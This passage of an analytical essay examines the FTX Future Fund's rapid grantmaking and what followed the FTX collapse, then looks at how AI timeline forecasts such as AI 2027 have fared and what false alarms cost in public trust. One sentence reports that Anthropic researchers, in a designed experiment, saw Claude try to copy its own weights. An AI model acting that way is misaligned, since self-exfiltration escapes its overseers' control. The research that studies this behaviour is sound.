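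The team's published reasons for hurrying were mostly about money and experiments. In May, *EA and the current funding situation* (MacAskill, 2022) explained why MacAskill, who was on the fund's team, wanted effective altruists to give much faster. He wanted this even though he was unusually sympathetic to patient philanthropy and didn't think the next decade was dramatically more likely to be decisive than the 2070s. He cited an estimate that Bankman-Fried was worth $24 billion. Even if the fund gave away $300 million that year, it would fall $1.2 billion short of spending just the expected returns on the fortunes of Bankman-Fried and his FTX colleague Gary Wang.

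MacAskill thought that, with so much money available, long desk research into small and medium-sized grants had become less worthwhile, and that funders should more often pay for a project and see whether it worked. He also wanted to build organisations that could use large sums later, which would leave open the choice of whether to spend them. In arguing for faster giving, he wrote that people who expect transformative AI within their lifetimes should spend more than others, but a lifetime is much longer than the timelines of a few years that worry people now.

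### How carefully the fund checked its grants

By May 2022, some people in the effective altruism community feared that the fund was handing out money with almost no checks. Beckstead (2022), in *Some clarifications on the Future Fund's approach to grantmaking*, accepted that spending too quickly and without enough oversight was a reasonable worry, but said this picture of the fund was wrong. Before a typical grant went out:

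- a staff member or regrantor recommended it;
- a staff member looked for warning signs and, where needed, colleagues reviewed legal, reputational and other risks;
- technical experts reviewed it if the subject required them;
- a second staff member endorsed it;
- someone else reviewed it independently and gave final approval.

Two people read every application to the open call, and at least two more experts read most of those the fund accepted. Complicated cases could take as long as needed. For regrants, the staff focused on avoiding harm and mostly let the regrantor judge quality.

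The fund had also prepared for quick decisions. Staff designed most of the regranting programme in early January, then spent much of the time before its full launch in April asking people what could go wrong, writing guidance and testing the programme on a small group. Choosing a trustworthy regrantor can replace part of the vetting of each grant that person makes, but a mistake in that choice affects all of those grants.

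These checks were more thorough than the fund's reputation suggested, but they involved little formal analysis. Beckstead said staff usually estimated cost-effectiveness only when they disagreed about a large grant or a whole field, which was a minority of cases. One reader wanted the fund to publish such estimates, because outsiders otherwise had to guess why it had chosen a project before they could criticise the choice.

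Another reader questioned how a team that could not give useful feedback on 1,700 applications could judge them well enough to allocate hundreds of millions of dollars. Beckstead answered that the open call would account for only part of the giving and that larger grants often took longer than two weeks. He also thought feedback would take significant staff time and risk angry replies. Others pointed out that a few standard explanations would take little time and give applicants more information than no feedback.

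By June the team was pleased with regranting. Few of the grants looked wasteful to staff, who estimated that they would probably have been happy to make about 80% of them, by value, without deferring to the regrantor. They might have refused the rest, about $6 million, under their usual approach. Regranting also took less than half as much staff time per dollar as the open call. More than half of the regrantors had made no grants, so a small number of people were making most of the decisions.

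The open call took about twice as much time as planned, and the 14-day target made it more distracting. The team had hoped to attract founders from outside the community, but most of the good applications came from people already in it or already working on the same problems. A reader objected that three weeks was too short for an outsider with a full-time job to find the call and develop a proposal. If so, the rush made the selection worse before anyone reviewed an application, and more time to apply might have helped more than a longer review.

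The team was judging its own work after four months, when most projects had hardly begun. The writer Trevor Klee was much less positive in September. According to a summary of his post, he argued that giving away so much money so quickly would attract opportunists to the community (Klee, 2022). That risk is plausible, but the fund's own figures can't show whether it happened, because a skilled opportunist would look like a good applicant in the first few months.

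### What happened when FTX collapsed

FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, and the fund lost its source of money. The whole team, including Beckstead and Aschenbrenner, resigned on 10 November, saying they had "fundamental questions about the legitimacy and integrity" of the businesses that had paid for the fund. Fortune's *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried charity FTX Future Fund have quit* (2022) reported that they expected the fund to be unable to honour many of the grants it had promised. Bankman-Fried is now serving a 25-year prison sentence for fraud.

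The fund's quick decisions did not cause the fraud. Its grantmakers were checking the recipients, and they would not have learned how FTX treated its customers' deposits by spending another month on each application. The collapse is good evidence about how much scrutiny a donor needs and about the danger of relying on one donor, but poor evidence about whether the fund chose good projects.

Some people in the community had doubts about Bankman-Fried well before November. In the comments on the resignation statement, the head of Lightcone Infrastructure, which had received a $2 million grant, wrote that almost everyone he had asked told him to assume Bankman-Fried lied more than most people. None of them had expected large-scale fraud. A former employee of Alameda Research, Bankman-Fried's trading firm, remembered telling at least a handful of people that Bankman-Fried belonged in jail, but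 thought they had taken this as an exaggeration.

These recollections were written after the collapse, and other former employees disputed some of the claims about Alameda. But they suggest that someone who systematically interviewed Bankman-Fried's former colleagues would have heard serious concerns. The interviews might not have uncovered the fraud, which professional investors also missed, but they could have persuaded the team to keep more distance from FTX or to warn grantees not to depend on it.

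A funder only has to investigate a donor once, no matter how many grants follow. If the team had delayed the whole fund by four weeks to do this, the fund would have lost 1.7% of its value, even with a 20% chance of AI arriving each year. So short timelines are a very weak excuse for not investigating a major donor.

The head of Lightcone accepted money from FTX despite his doubts. He thought taking it would leave other funders with more to spend elsewhere, and he expected it to come with more freedom. But he went to a different funder for a loan to buy property, because he didn't want a long financial relationship with FTX. One commenter suggested that grantees publicly state their reservations when they accept money, so that taking it doesn't look like endorsing the donor.

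In May, another forum user, Peter Wildeford, had asked Beckstead whether it was a mistake to put "FTX" in the fund's name, since a scandal at the company could then damage effective altruism. Nobody from the fund answered the question.

### Grantees who had relied on the money

People who had left jobs or hired staff because of a promised grant had to find the money elsewhere. One grantee had quit a job and moved to another country, and then had to pay to move back. In the days after FTX collapsed, Jack Lewars, who worked on charitable fundraising, warned in *What might FTX mean for effective giving and EA funding* (Lewars, 2022) that some organisations had taken on fixed costs, such as buildings, without properly considering what would happen if their funding stopped. His warning implies that grantees also need to investigate their funders.

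Paying quickly can protect grantees if a donor goes bankrupt. A grantee who was promised two years of salary in half-yearly instalments would have received only a quarter of it if the donor had gone bankrupt after five months. If the funder had paid everything in advance, the grantee could have finished the project, unless the bankruptcy estate demanded the money back.

A researcher who received two FTX grants worth $33,000 in summer 2022 understood that FTX's bankruptcy estate could easily recover payments made in the last 90 days before the bankruptcy, and could try to recover earlier ones for up to two years after it. The estate may have written to her once, but she suspected a scam and ignored the email.

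About a fifth of her money was still unspent when FTX failed. After the legal deadline passed in November 2024, she decided she should not keep it, since it had been stolen from customers. She wrote to the estate for months without a reply, and then planned to give the money to Feeding America, a hunger charity. She thought other grantees should also give up what they hadn't spent or earned, unless it would cause them serious hardship. She did not think anyone should have to repay wages for work they had done.

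The prizes for changing the fund's mind about AI disappeared too. Beckstead told entrants that the fund was very unlikely to pay them and suggested saving their work for a contest that another funder was planning. Open Philanthropy ran that contest in 2023 with $225,000 in prizes, much less than the $1.5 million a single entry could have won from the Future Fund. When one donor fails, other funders can replace some of the money but may not be able to replace all of it, and an organisation that has to pay salaries can't wait months for them to decide.

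### Quick and slow funders since 2022

Regranting continued after the Future Fund closed. Manifund, a platform founded in 2022, gives regrantors budgets of $50,000 to $400,000 and pays out grants in under a week, according to Longterm Wiki, an unofficial reference site. Even the largest of these budgets is far smaller than the few million dollars some FTX regrantors had, which limits how much one regrantor can waste through bad judgement.

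Lightcone Commons, a platform that started in 2026, lets funders share the work of evaluating projects. Evaluators rank the projects, and each funder chooses which evaluators to rely on and how heavily. If several funders want to support the same project, they split the cost in proportion to how much each is giving. The Survival and Flourishing Fund and Lightspeed Grants developed this method, and funders have used it to distribute more than $100 million, according to *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* (2026).

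The platform expects to give $15–25 million in its first round, with further rounds about every three months. Someone who applies at a random time will wait six or seven weeks on average for the next round to begin. With a 20% yearly chance of AI arriving, that wait reduces a project's value by nearly 3%, which is worth accepting to get several expert opinions. The wait is a much bigger problem for someone who has to answer a job offer within days, so fixed rounds work best alongside a funder that accepts applications at any time.

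For many years that funder was the Long-Term Future Fund. It made more than 820 grants from 2017 until it closed in August 2026, totaling just under $35 million, about a quarter of what the Future Fund committed in four months. The average grant was about $43,000, which suited individuals and new projects that larger funders found too small to assess.

The departing head of the fund gave several reasons for closing it. Other funders had started making similar grants, and the fund's managers had other valuable work to do. Some of the grants they liked most, such as those to individuals, companies or projects close to policy, were also legally complicated and took disproportionate time. The head had gradually begun to consider only what the fund's host charity could comfortably handle. Fixing that requires better legal support or a different legal structure, rather than lighter vetting of projects.

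EA Funds created the Transformative AI Fund to replace it, with full-time staff and grants usually below $150,000. EA Funds argues that applicants who can't get money in time may choose something safer, such as a doctorate or a secure job that does less good. This is plausible for the same reason that the 24-hour decision helped the law student, but it doesn't estimate how many people a slow decision has driven away. Without that number, nobody can compare the harm from slow decisions with the harm from hasty ones.

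The new fund has not promised to decide within a set time. It plans to publish its actual response times in quarterly reports, the first due before the end of 2026, and warns that decisions will be slower while its staff learn. This is more cautious than the Future Fund's 14-day target, which its staff found hard to meet when 1,700 applications arrived. But applicants can't plan around a decision if they don't know when it will come, so even a rough estimate would help.

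### Did the quick grants work?

The Future Fund planned to review its regranting programme systematically after the trial ended in October 2022, and was working on a standard way to estimate how much good its grants did. The team resigned about a month after the trial ended. The fund's June report is still useful for information on staff time and the number of applications, but it describes what the grants paid for and contains little about what they achieved.

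Donors also have little independent advice about the newer funds. Giving What We Can's *Effective Altruism Funds* says that the organisation evaluated the Long-Term Future Fund in 2023 and decided to rely on it for recommendations, but has not yet evaluated the Transformative AI Fund. Its *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* explains that the earlier result can't simply carry over, because the new fund has different staff and scope. These evaluations assess whether donors should trust a fund's judgement, but don't compare projects that received a quick grant with similar projects that didn't.

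Parker Whitfill, a reader of the June report, suggested a way to make that comparison. If a funder scores its applications, an evaluator can compare the projects just above and just below the cut-off a few years later. The two groups were almost equally promising when they applied, so the money would probably explain a large difference in what they achieved. The same method could test quick decisions if a funder reviewed a random half of its applications in three days and the other half in four weeks.

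The Future Fund's records would have suited this comparison unusually well. Its first reviewers scored applications out of ten, and it chose some participants in its regranting programme partly at random. The fund's collapse makes the comparison harder, since some successful applicants never received all of their money. But an evaluator could still follow the people the fund paid in full. Their grants are now more than four years old, which is long enough to see whether the students stayed in the field and the new organisations survived.

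## Forecasts that pass their date and the loss of trust

People who expect transformative AI soon also have to decide what to tell the public. Naming a near date may persuade a government or company to act in time, but it puts the whole field's credibility at risk.

The field can lose trust even if a forecast was reasonable, for example when journalists report the most likely year in a forecaster's probability distribution as a prediction and that year passes without the event. In his Forethought essay, Ord writes that academics may hope people will take a named year as a median, but most people treat it as the date from which they can complain that nothing has happened. In March 2026 he expected some of this in 2027, because a great many people had heard of the AI 2027 scenario and many news outlets had reported it as a sharp prediction.

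### How a scenario became a prediction

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a fictional company that, during 2027, automates AI research and builds superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human). The writers called the story their "best guess" and said they aimed for "predictive accuracy", but added that it showed only one of many possible futures.

By the time AI 2027 came out, Kokotajlo's median for AGI had moved from 2027 to 2028, and his co-author Eli Lifland's was 2031. Both therefore thought AGI was more likely to arrive after 2027 than by the end of it, although 2027 was still the most likely single year. The team considered setting the story about a year later, but kept the original dates and mentioned the change in forecast in a footnote.

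In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland explained that vague claims are more likely to be true, but specific ones can be useful even when each is unlikely. The authors were open about their doubts about the date. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, the announcement on Scott Alexander's blog, was subtitled "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". But the only year in the scenario's title was 2027, and almost a million people visited its website within a few weeks.

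In early 2026 several newspapers and magazines reported that Kokotajlo had delayed his forecast. One headline said he had "Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027". AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* objected that the group had never been confident about 2027. Some articles also compared the year the group had previously considered most likely with a new median. With Kokotajlo's January median of December 2030, that comparison gives a delay of more than three years, but his median had moved by only about two and a half.

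The group acknowledged that it had not reported its old medians prominently. It had already added a note about its uncertainty to the scenario in November 2025. After the articles appeared, it changed its website to show Kokotajlo's forecast first, because journalists had mistaken Lifland's for his.

The same thing has happened to later forecasts. *Her şeyini riske atıp uyardı*, an article about Kokotajlo in the Turkish newspaper Sözcü, said in its headline that "it" would begin in 2028. The body of the article gave a roughly 50% chance of superintelligence by 2029 and put the start of mass unemployment between 2028 and 2030.

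Forecasters sometimes leave important conditions out of their own headlines. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues subtitled their update "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". In the text, they wrote that a Superhuman AI Researcher was likely in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slowed development much.

### Missed, partly met and not yet due

A long, detailed scenario will almost certainly be wrong somewhere, so it makes little sense to treat the whole thing as a prediction. But readers can check its individual claims and compare its pace with that of real events.

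The AI Futures Project graded its own scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). It found that progress on quantitative measures was about 65% as fast as the scenario predicted, and that most of the scenario's qualitative predictions for 2025 were on pace.

| Measure | AI 2027 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
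| Leading company's annualised revenue in late 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company reaches a $500 billion valuation | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's advantage over its US rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

The authors graded their own work, which may lead to generous scores, but they chose a fairly harsh method. They averaged by category because nearly half of the 15 predictions were about computing power. Averaging all the predictions individually would have given 75%. One reader complained that some descriptions were too vague to grade, such as the claim that companies would update their models "frequently".

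At 65% of the scenario's pace, the step from fully automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff shifted the forecast to mid-2028 through mid-2030.

Later results were better for the scenario on some measures. In the scenario, the largest AI company was earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was actually earning around $65 billion. In a comment on Second Thoughts, which had examined the grading, Lifland said revenue had moved further ahead of the predictions since February. In November the group estimated that AI's speedup of AI research was about five months ahead of the scenario.

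Naam reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. He found that between June and October 2026, the length of tasks OpenAI's systems could complete with 80% success in real research work grew far more slowly than AI 2027 implied. Naam used little or no data from Anthropic, which had not released enough detail, so progress could be ahead of the scenario at Anthropic and behind it at OpenAI.

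Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made more direct predictions. In January 2025 he said that AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things" was "most likely to happen in 2026-2027". A month later he said that systems like a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" would arrive "possibly by 2026 or 2027 (and almost certainly no later than 2030)". If such AI doesn't exist by the end of 2027, the January statement will have been wrong about the most likely date. The February statement could still hold until 2030, because it described arrival by 2026 or 2027 only as possible.

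Anthropic has also predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* tried to define this prediction precisely enough to test, and argued that it was unlikely to come true. It gave Anthropic some credit for making a prediction at all, but said that predictions of intermediate steps would have helped, because outsiders could have used them to check progress before the final date.

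Amodei's clearest missed forecast was about programming. According to the critical essay *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble*, he predicted in March 2025 that AI would write 90% of code by September. He later said this was true within Anthropic and some companies it worked with, and then that it was true of many teams but not uniformly. That may be accurate, but it is a much narrower claim than his original forecast.

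Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly of the FTX Future Fund, argued in his 2024 essay "Situational Awareness" that AGI by 2027 was plausible. The same critic called the essay "extremely dubious" and objected to its claim that simple improvements would reveal much greater abilities in existing models. The forecast's date hasn't passed, and even if 2027 ends without AGI, that would not prove that AGI by then had been implausible.

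Other people have made forecasts that are easier to score. *2025 in AI predictions* lists Elon Musk's claim that AI would "probably be smarter than any single human" in 2025, and rates it mostly false. Sceptics have made dated forecasts too. In *My AI Predictions for 2027*, one reader of AI 2027 predicted that AI would still not be meaningfully improving itself by the end of 2027.

| Claim | Due | Position in December 2026 |
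|---|---|---|
| Musk: AI smarter than any single human | End of 2025 | Mostly missed |
| Amodei: AI writes 90% of code | September 2025 | Missed across the industry |
| AI 2027: its claims about 2025 | End of 2025 | Partly met |
| Anthropic: powerful AI | Early 2027 | Not yet due |
| Amodei: AI smarter than almost all humans | Most likely by the end of 2027 | Not yet due |
| Aschenbrenner: AGI plausible | 2027 | Not yet due |
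| *My AI Predictions for 2027*: no meaningful self-improvement | End of 2027 | Not yet due |

The most famous claims about AGI haven't been proven wrong yet. The dates for several of them fall within about a year of each other, so if 2027 passes without the predicted events, many people could lose credibility at once.

### The charge of crying wolf

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher who studies AI risk, feared in 2023 that the campaign to warn about extinction from AI had succeeded too soon. Hundreds of prominent scientists and executives had just begun to join it. He thought dangerous AI was probably more than ten years away, and imagined people in 2028 looking back on the warnings as silly. If that happened, political leaders who had embarrassed themselves once would be harder to persuade as the danger got closer.

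He recommended telling the public plainly that nobody knew the date and that it was quite likely to be more than a decade away. He argued that work should still start early because AI might come sooner and preparation would take a long time. He also wanted AI safety advocates to stay on good terms with researchers who study present-day harms, since for several years events might seem to prove those researchers right.

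One reader answered that even if transformative AI took 20 or 30 years, AI would keep doing impressive things in the meantime, so few people would dismiss the early warnings. Ó hÉigeartaigh thought this was a strong counterargument. But another reader expected people to enjoy the benefits of AI, see little serious harm and conclude that the warnings had been wrong. Progress since 2023 supports the first reader's view of the technology, but we can't infer from it whether people who are impressed by AI will also worry about it.

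In early 2025, Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse examined the charge of crying wolf. She first looked at the common claim that people have always expected new technology to end the world. Victorian doctors feared that train journeys could drive passengers mad, but she found no serious prediction that trains or electricity would destroy humanity. Some people feared that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, would create a black hole. Physicists could answer them with a detailed consensus that it was safe, whereas AI researchers have no such consensus about AI.

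The Y2K computer bug is a more useful comparison because it shows how a warning that works can later look like one that was never needed. Programmers spent years fixing the problem before 1 January 2000. Because little went wrong that day, many people remember it as a false alarm.

Hastings-Woodhouse then asked on Twitter for specific predictions of AI disaster that had already failed, and received none that met her standard. Fewer than 10,000 people saw the request, and her followers mostly shared her views, so she could easily have missed some. She did find proposed regulations that now look too strict. For example, one nonprofit called for strict rules on AI models above a certain size, although companies had already released larger ones.

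She argued that proposing a precaution is different from predicting a disaster, and logically she is right, since someone who supports smoke alarms hasn't predicted a fire. But a warning can also lose people's trust because of what it leaves out, even if it contains no failed prediction. One popular social media account announced that Anthropic had caught its Claude model trying to steal its own weights, the numbers that make up the model, but didn't mention that researchers had designed the situation as an experiment. A co-author of the research objected to the post.

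She accepted that it would become fair to accuse the field of crying wolf if AI capable of disempowering humanity had not arrived within ten years, by about 2035.

Alexander offers a different defence in a post on Astral Codex Ten. He imagines a doctor who warns a patient not to take 100 milligrams of an untested drug. The patient takes it and is fine. The same happens at 250 and 500 milligrams. The patient stops listening, takes 1,000 milligrams and dies. Each warning was sensible, because some dose had to be dangerous and nobody knew which.

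Alexander thinks AI is similar, because it will eventually become powerful enough to be dangerous. When a bill proposed safety tests for very large models, some people objected that earlier, smaller models had turned out to be safe. He answers that this shows only that the danger threshold is higher. He doesn't defend every repeated warning this way. If someone announces before each election that the winner will become a dictator, nothing makes the danger grow from one election to the next, and listeners should gradually stop believing them.

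How quickly listeners should stop believing a person's warnings depends on the probability the person gave. Suppose listeners start out thinking it equally likely that a danger has a 2% chance of happening each time or no chance at all. If it doesn't happen on three occasions, they should still give the 2% estimate a 48.5% chance of being right. If the estimate had been 90% each time, they should now give it only about a 0.1% chance of being right.

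Alexander co-wrote AI 2027, so he has an interest in this rule. But the rule doesn't protect him from every criticism, because it counts heavily against anyone who says a disaster is nearly certain.

### How much trust an alarm can afford to lose

Katja Grace, who has led large surveys of AI researchers, thinks people worry too much about raising false alarms. On her blog, World Spirit Sock Puppet, she argues that if a disaster would be 100 times as bad as a false alarm, it is worth raising up to 99 false alarms to prevent it.

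Her argument works if people listen to the hundredth alarm as carefully as the first. A simple calculation with illustrative numbers shows what happens if they don't.

Suppose an alarm costs 1 and a disaster costs 100. Half of the audience listens, which halves the expected harm. If the disaster has a 5% chance of happening, the alarm's expected value is

0.05 × 100 × 0.5 − 1 = 1.5.

Now suppose a second danger, with a 50% chance, will follow later. If a false alarm reduces the listening share by *d*, the second disaster will do 0.5 × 100 × *d* more harm on average. The first alarm has a 95% chance of being false, so the expected loss is

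0.95 × 50 × *d* = 47.5*d*.

When *d* is about 0.03, this equals the 1.5 gained. If a false alarm reduces the share who listen from 50% to less than about 47%, staying silent would have been better.

Alexander's rule gives a rough idea of how many people would stop listening. This assumes that listeners start with even odds that the forecaster has noticed a real danger or is imagining one, and that the share who listen matches their trust. The table shows what happens if the true chance is 5% but the audience hears a different figure.

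| Chance the audience hears | Share listening after a false alarm | Overall value of the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 48.7% | +0.9 |
| 12% | 46.8% | About 0 |
| 25% | 42.9% | −1.9 |
| 50% | 33.3% | −6.4 |
| Certain | 0% | −22.3 |

The alarm is worthwhile if people hear the correct figure and respond sensibly, but it does more harm than good if they hear a figure above about 12%. A headline that reports a small chance as a firm date can therefore make a worthwhile alarm harmful.

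The calculation leaves out the trust that a forecaster would gain by being right. If a correct alarm persuaded the whole audience to listen next time, the first alarm would still be worthwhile if it lost nearly 6 percentage points instead of 3, though that is a small margin too.

Raising an alarm is worth risking much more trust when the first danger is more likely. If the chance of disaster is 15%, the alarm is worth raising as long as a false alarm would lower trust by less than about 15 points. Above about 35%, it is worth raising even if a false alarm would destroy all trust.

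This helps to explain why people disagree about how strongly to warn about AI. Someone who accepts the November forecast of a 35–65% chance of AI better than top experts before 2028, and thinks such AI would have a 30% chance of causing a disaster, sees a 10–20% chance of disaster within about a year. They have good reason to risk some of their reputation by warning others, and much more reason than someone with Ord's forecast. Ord advises people who take long timelines seriously to be less willing to say things that would discredit them if AI took decades.

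The loss of trust also depends on when transformative AI arrives. If it arrives by the end of 2028, most of the people who named 2027 will look roughly right and will have had little time to lose influence. A somewhat later arrival, such as 2031, is probably the worst case, because officials may still remember the failed date when they most need to listen. If it arrives much later, forecasters would have more time to rebuild trust, but they could also have named several more wrong dates. Ord worries that by 2035 people working on AI risk may have lost much of their power for this reason.

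### When forecasts of slow progress fail

Forecasters can also lose trust by expecting too little. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results. He found that the general public and superforecasters (people with excellent records at predicting world events) had underestimated progress most. AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less. AI company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and Todd thinks readers would have done well to assume that whatever these leaders promised in six months would take 6 to 18 months.

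The largest errors were in forecasts about mathematics. In December 2024, a survey asked more than 1,000 AI researchers when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. Their median answer was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI claimed to have solved one, although mathematicians have not yet formally validated the result. Todd had given this a 7% chance of happening by December 2027.

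Someone who had given a 60% chance that an OpenAI model would do this in 2025 also missed. If the proof holds, that forecast was nine months too early and the researchers' median was nearly 28 years too late. Yet anyone could see at the end of 2025 that the first forecast had missed, whereas nobody could have called the researchers wrong until the problem was solved.

Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies had passed $100 billion by July. Todd expected AI to score 32% by the end of 2026 on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, but AI had reached 94% by September.

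Todd co-founded 80,000 Hours, which encourages people to work on AI risk, so his conclusion suits the organisation. But he reports his own mistakes, including a revenue forecast that may prove too high, and notes that most forecasters correctly expected little effect on employment or the wider economy by now.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that forecasters overestimated progress on some measures, and that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to make more aggressive benchmark forecasts. Respondents to one survey predicted a score of 88% on the SWE-bench coding test by the end of 2025, but the actual score was 81%. The claim that "almost everyone underestimated AI" is therefore too broad, although it fits mathematics and revenue well.

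In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander accuses the psychologist of repeatedly doubting that AI could get much more intelligent, starting around 2019 with GPT-2, an early language model. This is an opponent's account, but it illustrates an important difference in how people assign blame, since a person who says "not soon" rarely names a date on which they would admit to being wrong.

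The harm can still be large. Grace puts the harm of silence before a real disaster at 100 and the harm of a false alarm at 1. If officials had planned around the researchers' 2054 median, they would have had no reason to hurry. Grace proposes collecting detailed records of what people and movements predicted and scoring them properly. That would expose confident sceptics as well as people who raise too many alarms.

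### Has trust fallen?

The evidence so far is mostly anecdotal. In late 2024 Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, said that people were starting to discount AI safety advocates' predictions because companies kept releasing AI systems and the world did not end. Hastings-Woodhouse doubted that this was happening nearly as much as Roose implied.

A year later, the critic of Amodei's coding forecast complained in an essay that people in effective altruism kept pushing their dates back, joking that AI 2027 "was actually AI 2028" and had become AI 2029. One reader agreed that the movement would lose some credibility, but thought that even a 10% chance of transformative AI within the decade justified its work. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project moved its dates earlier again. That weakens the complaint, though people who only read headlines may trust a forecast less when it moves in both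 directions.

Rapid progress has also won over some sceptics. A former Vox journalist who criticised effective altruism's interest in AI in 2015 wrote in 2026 that he had been extremely wrong, and that he now had much more trust in the people who had taken AI seriously. He works for Coefficient Giving, so he isn't a neutral judge, but he was publicly admitting a mistake. A forum user who had thought AI would come to nothing also decided that the AI safety community had been right about progress, but still doubted that its work had made AI any safer.

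That distinction matters when measuring trust, because people can believe a forecaster about how fast AI is improving without believing that AI is dangerous or that the forecaster knows what to do about it.

Who gives a warning may matter as much as the date. In thezvi, Mowshowitz was frustrated that many people changed their minds only after METR's November report. He thought they should have done so months earlier, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already described a similar pace inside their companies. But outsiders have good reason to discount a company's claims about its own products, and METR had no product to sell. The response to its report suggests that independent measurements can persuade people who have learned to ignore company announcements.

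These reactions come from people who already follow AI closely, so they are weak evidence of how the wider public or most officials would react. Pollsters could learn more by asking the same people, before the end of 2027 and again in 2028, whether they trust AI safety researchers' forecasts and, separately, whether they think AI is dangerous. They would also need to ask about recent events, because a serious AI accident might make people take the danger more seriously without making them trust the forecasts more.

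### Preparing for the end of 2027

If 2027 ends without AI better than top experts, that would count against the AI Futures Project more heavily now than it would have in April 2025, when both Kokotajlo and Lifland expected AGI to take longer. Suppose a listener thinks the group's November forecast for such AI and a sceptic's 5% chance of it before 2028 are equally likely to be right. If no such AI appears by then, the listener's trust in the group should fall from 50% to between 27% and 41%. That is a substantial loss, but it would not justify ignoring the group altogether.

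The condition about a deliberate slowdown could make the result hard to judge. If companies pause some of their work in 2027, the group could argue that its forecast no longer applies. In 2025, the critic of Amodei's coding forecast predicted that believers would make this kind of excuse, claiming that safety measures had held AI back. The excuse might be true, as it was for Y2K. The group could avoid much of the argument by publishing now what would count as a substantial slowdown, such as how many companies would have to pause and for how long.

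Hastings-Woodhouse suggests relying less on dates. Advocates could promote policies that would work if dangerous AI arrived in 2027, while saying openly that it may take much longer. One reader objected that politicians won't act urgently on hedged warnings, and was willing to accept the damage to their own reputation if a forecast proved wrong. But a short warning can be both urgent and accurate. "There may be a one in ten chance of this by the end of next year" is easy to understand, and would still have been reasonable if dangerous AI didn't arrive by then.
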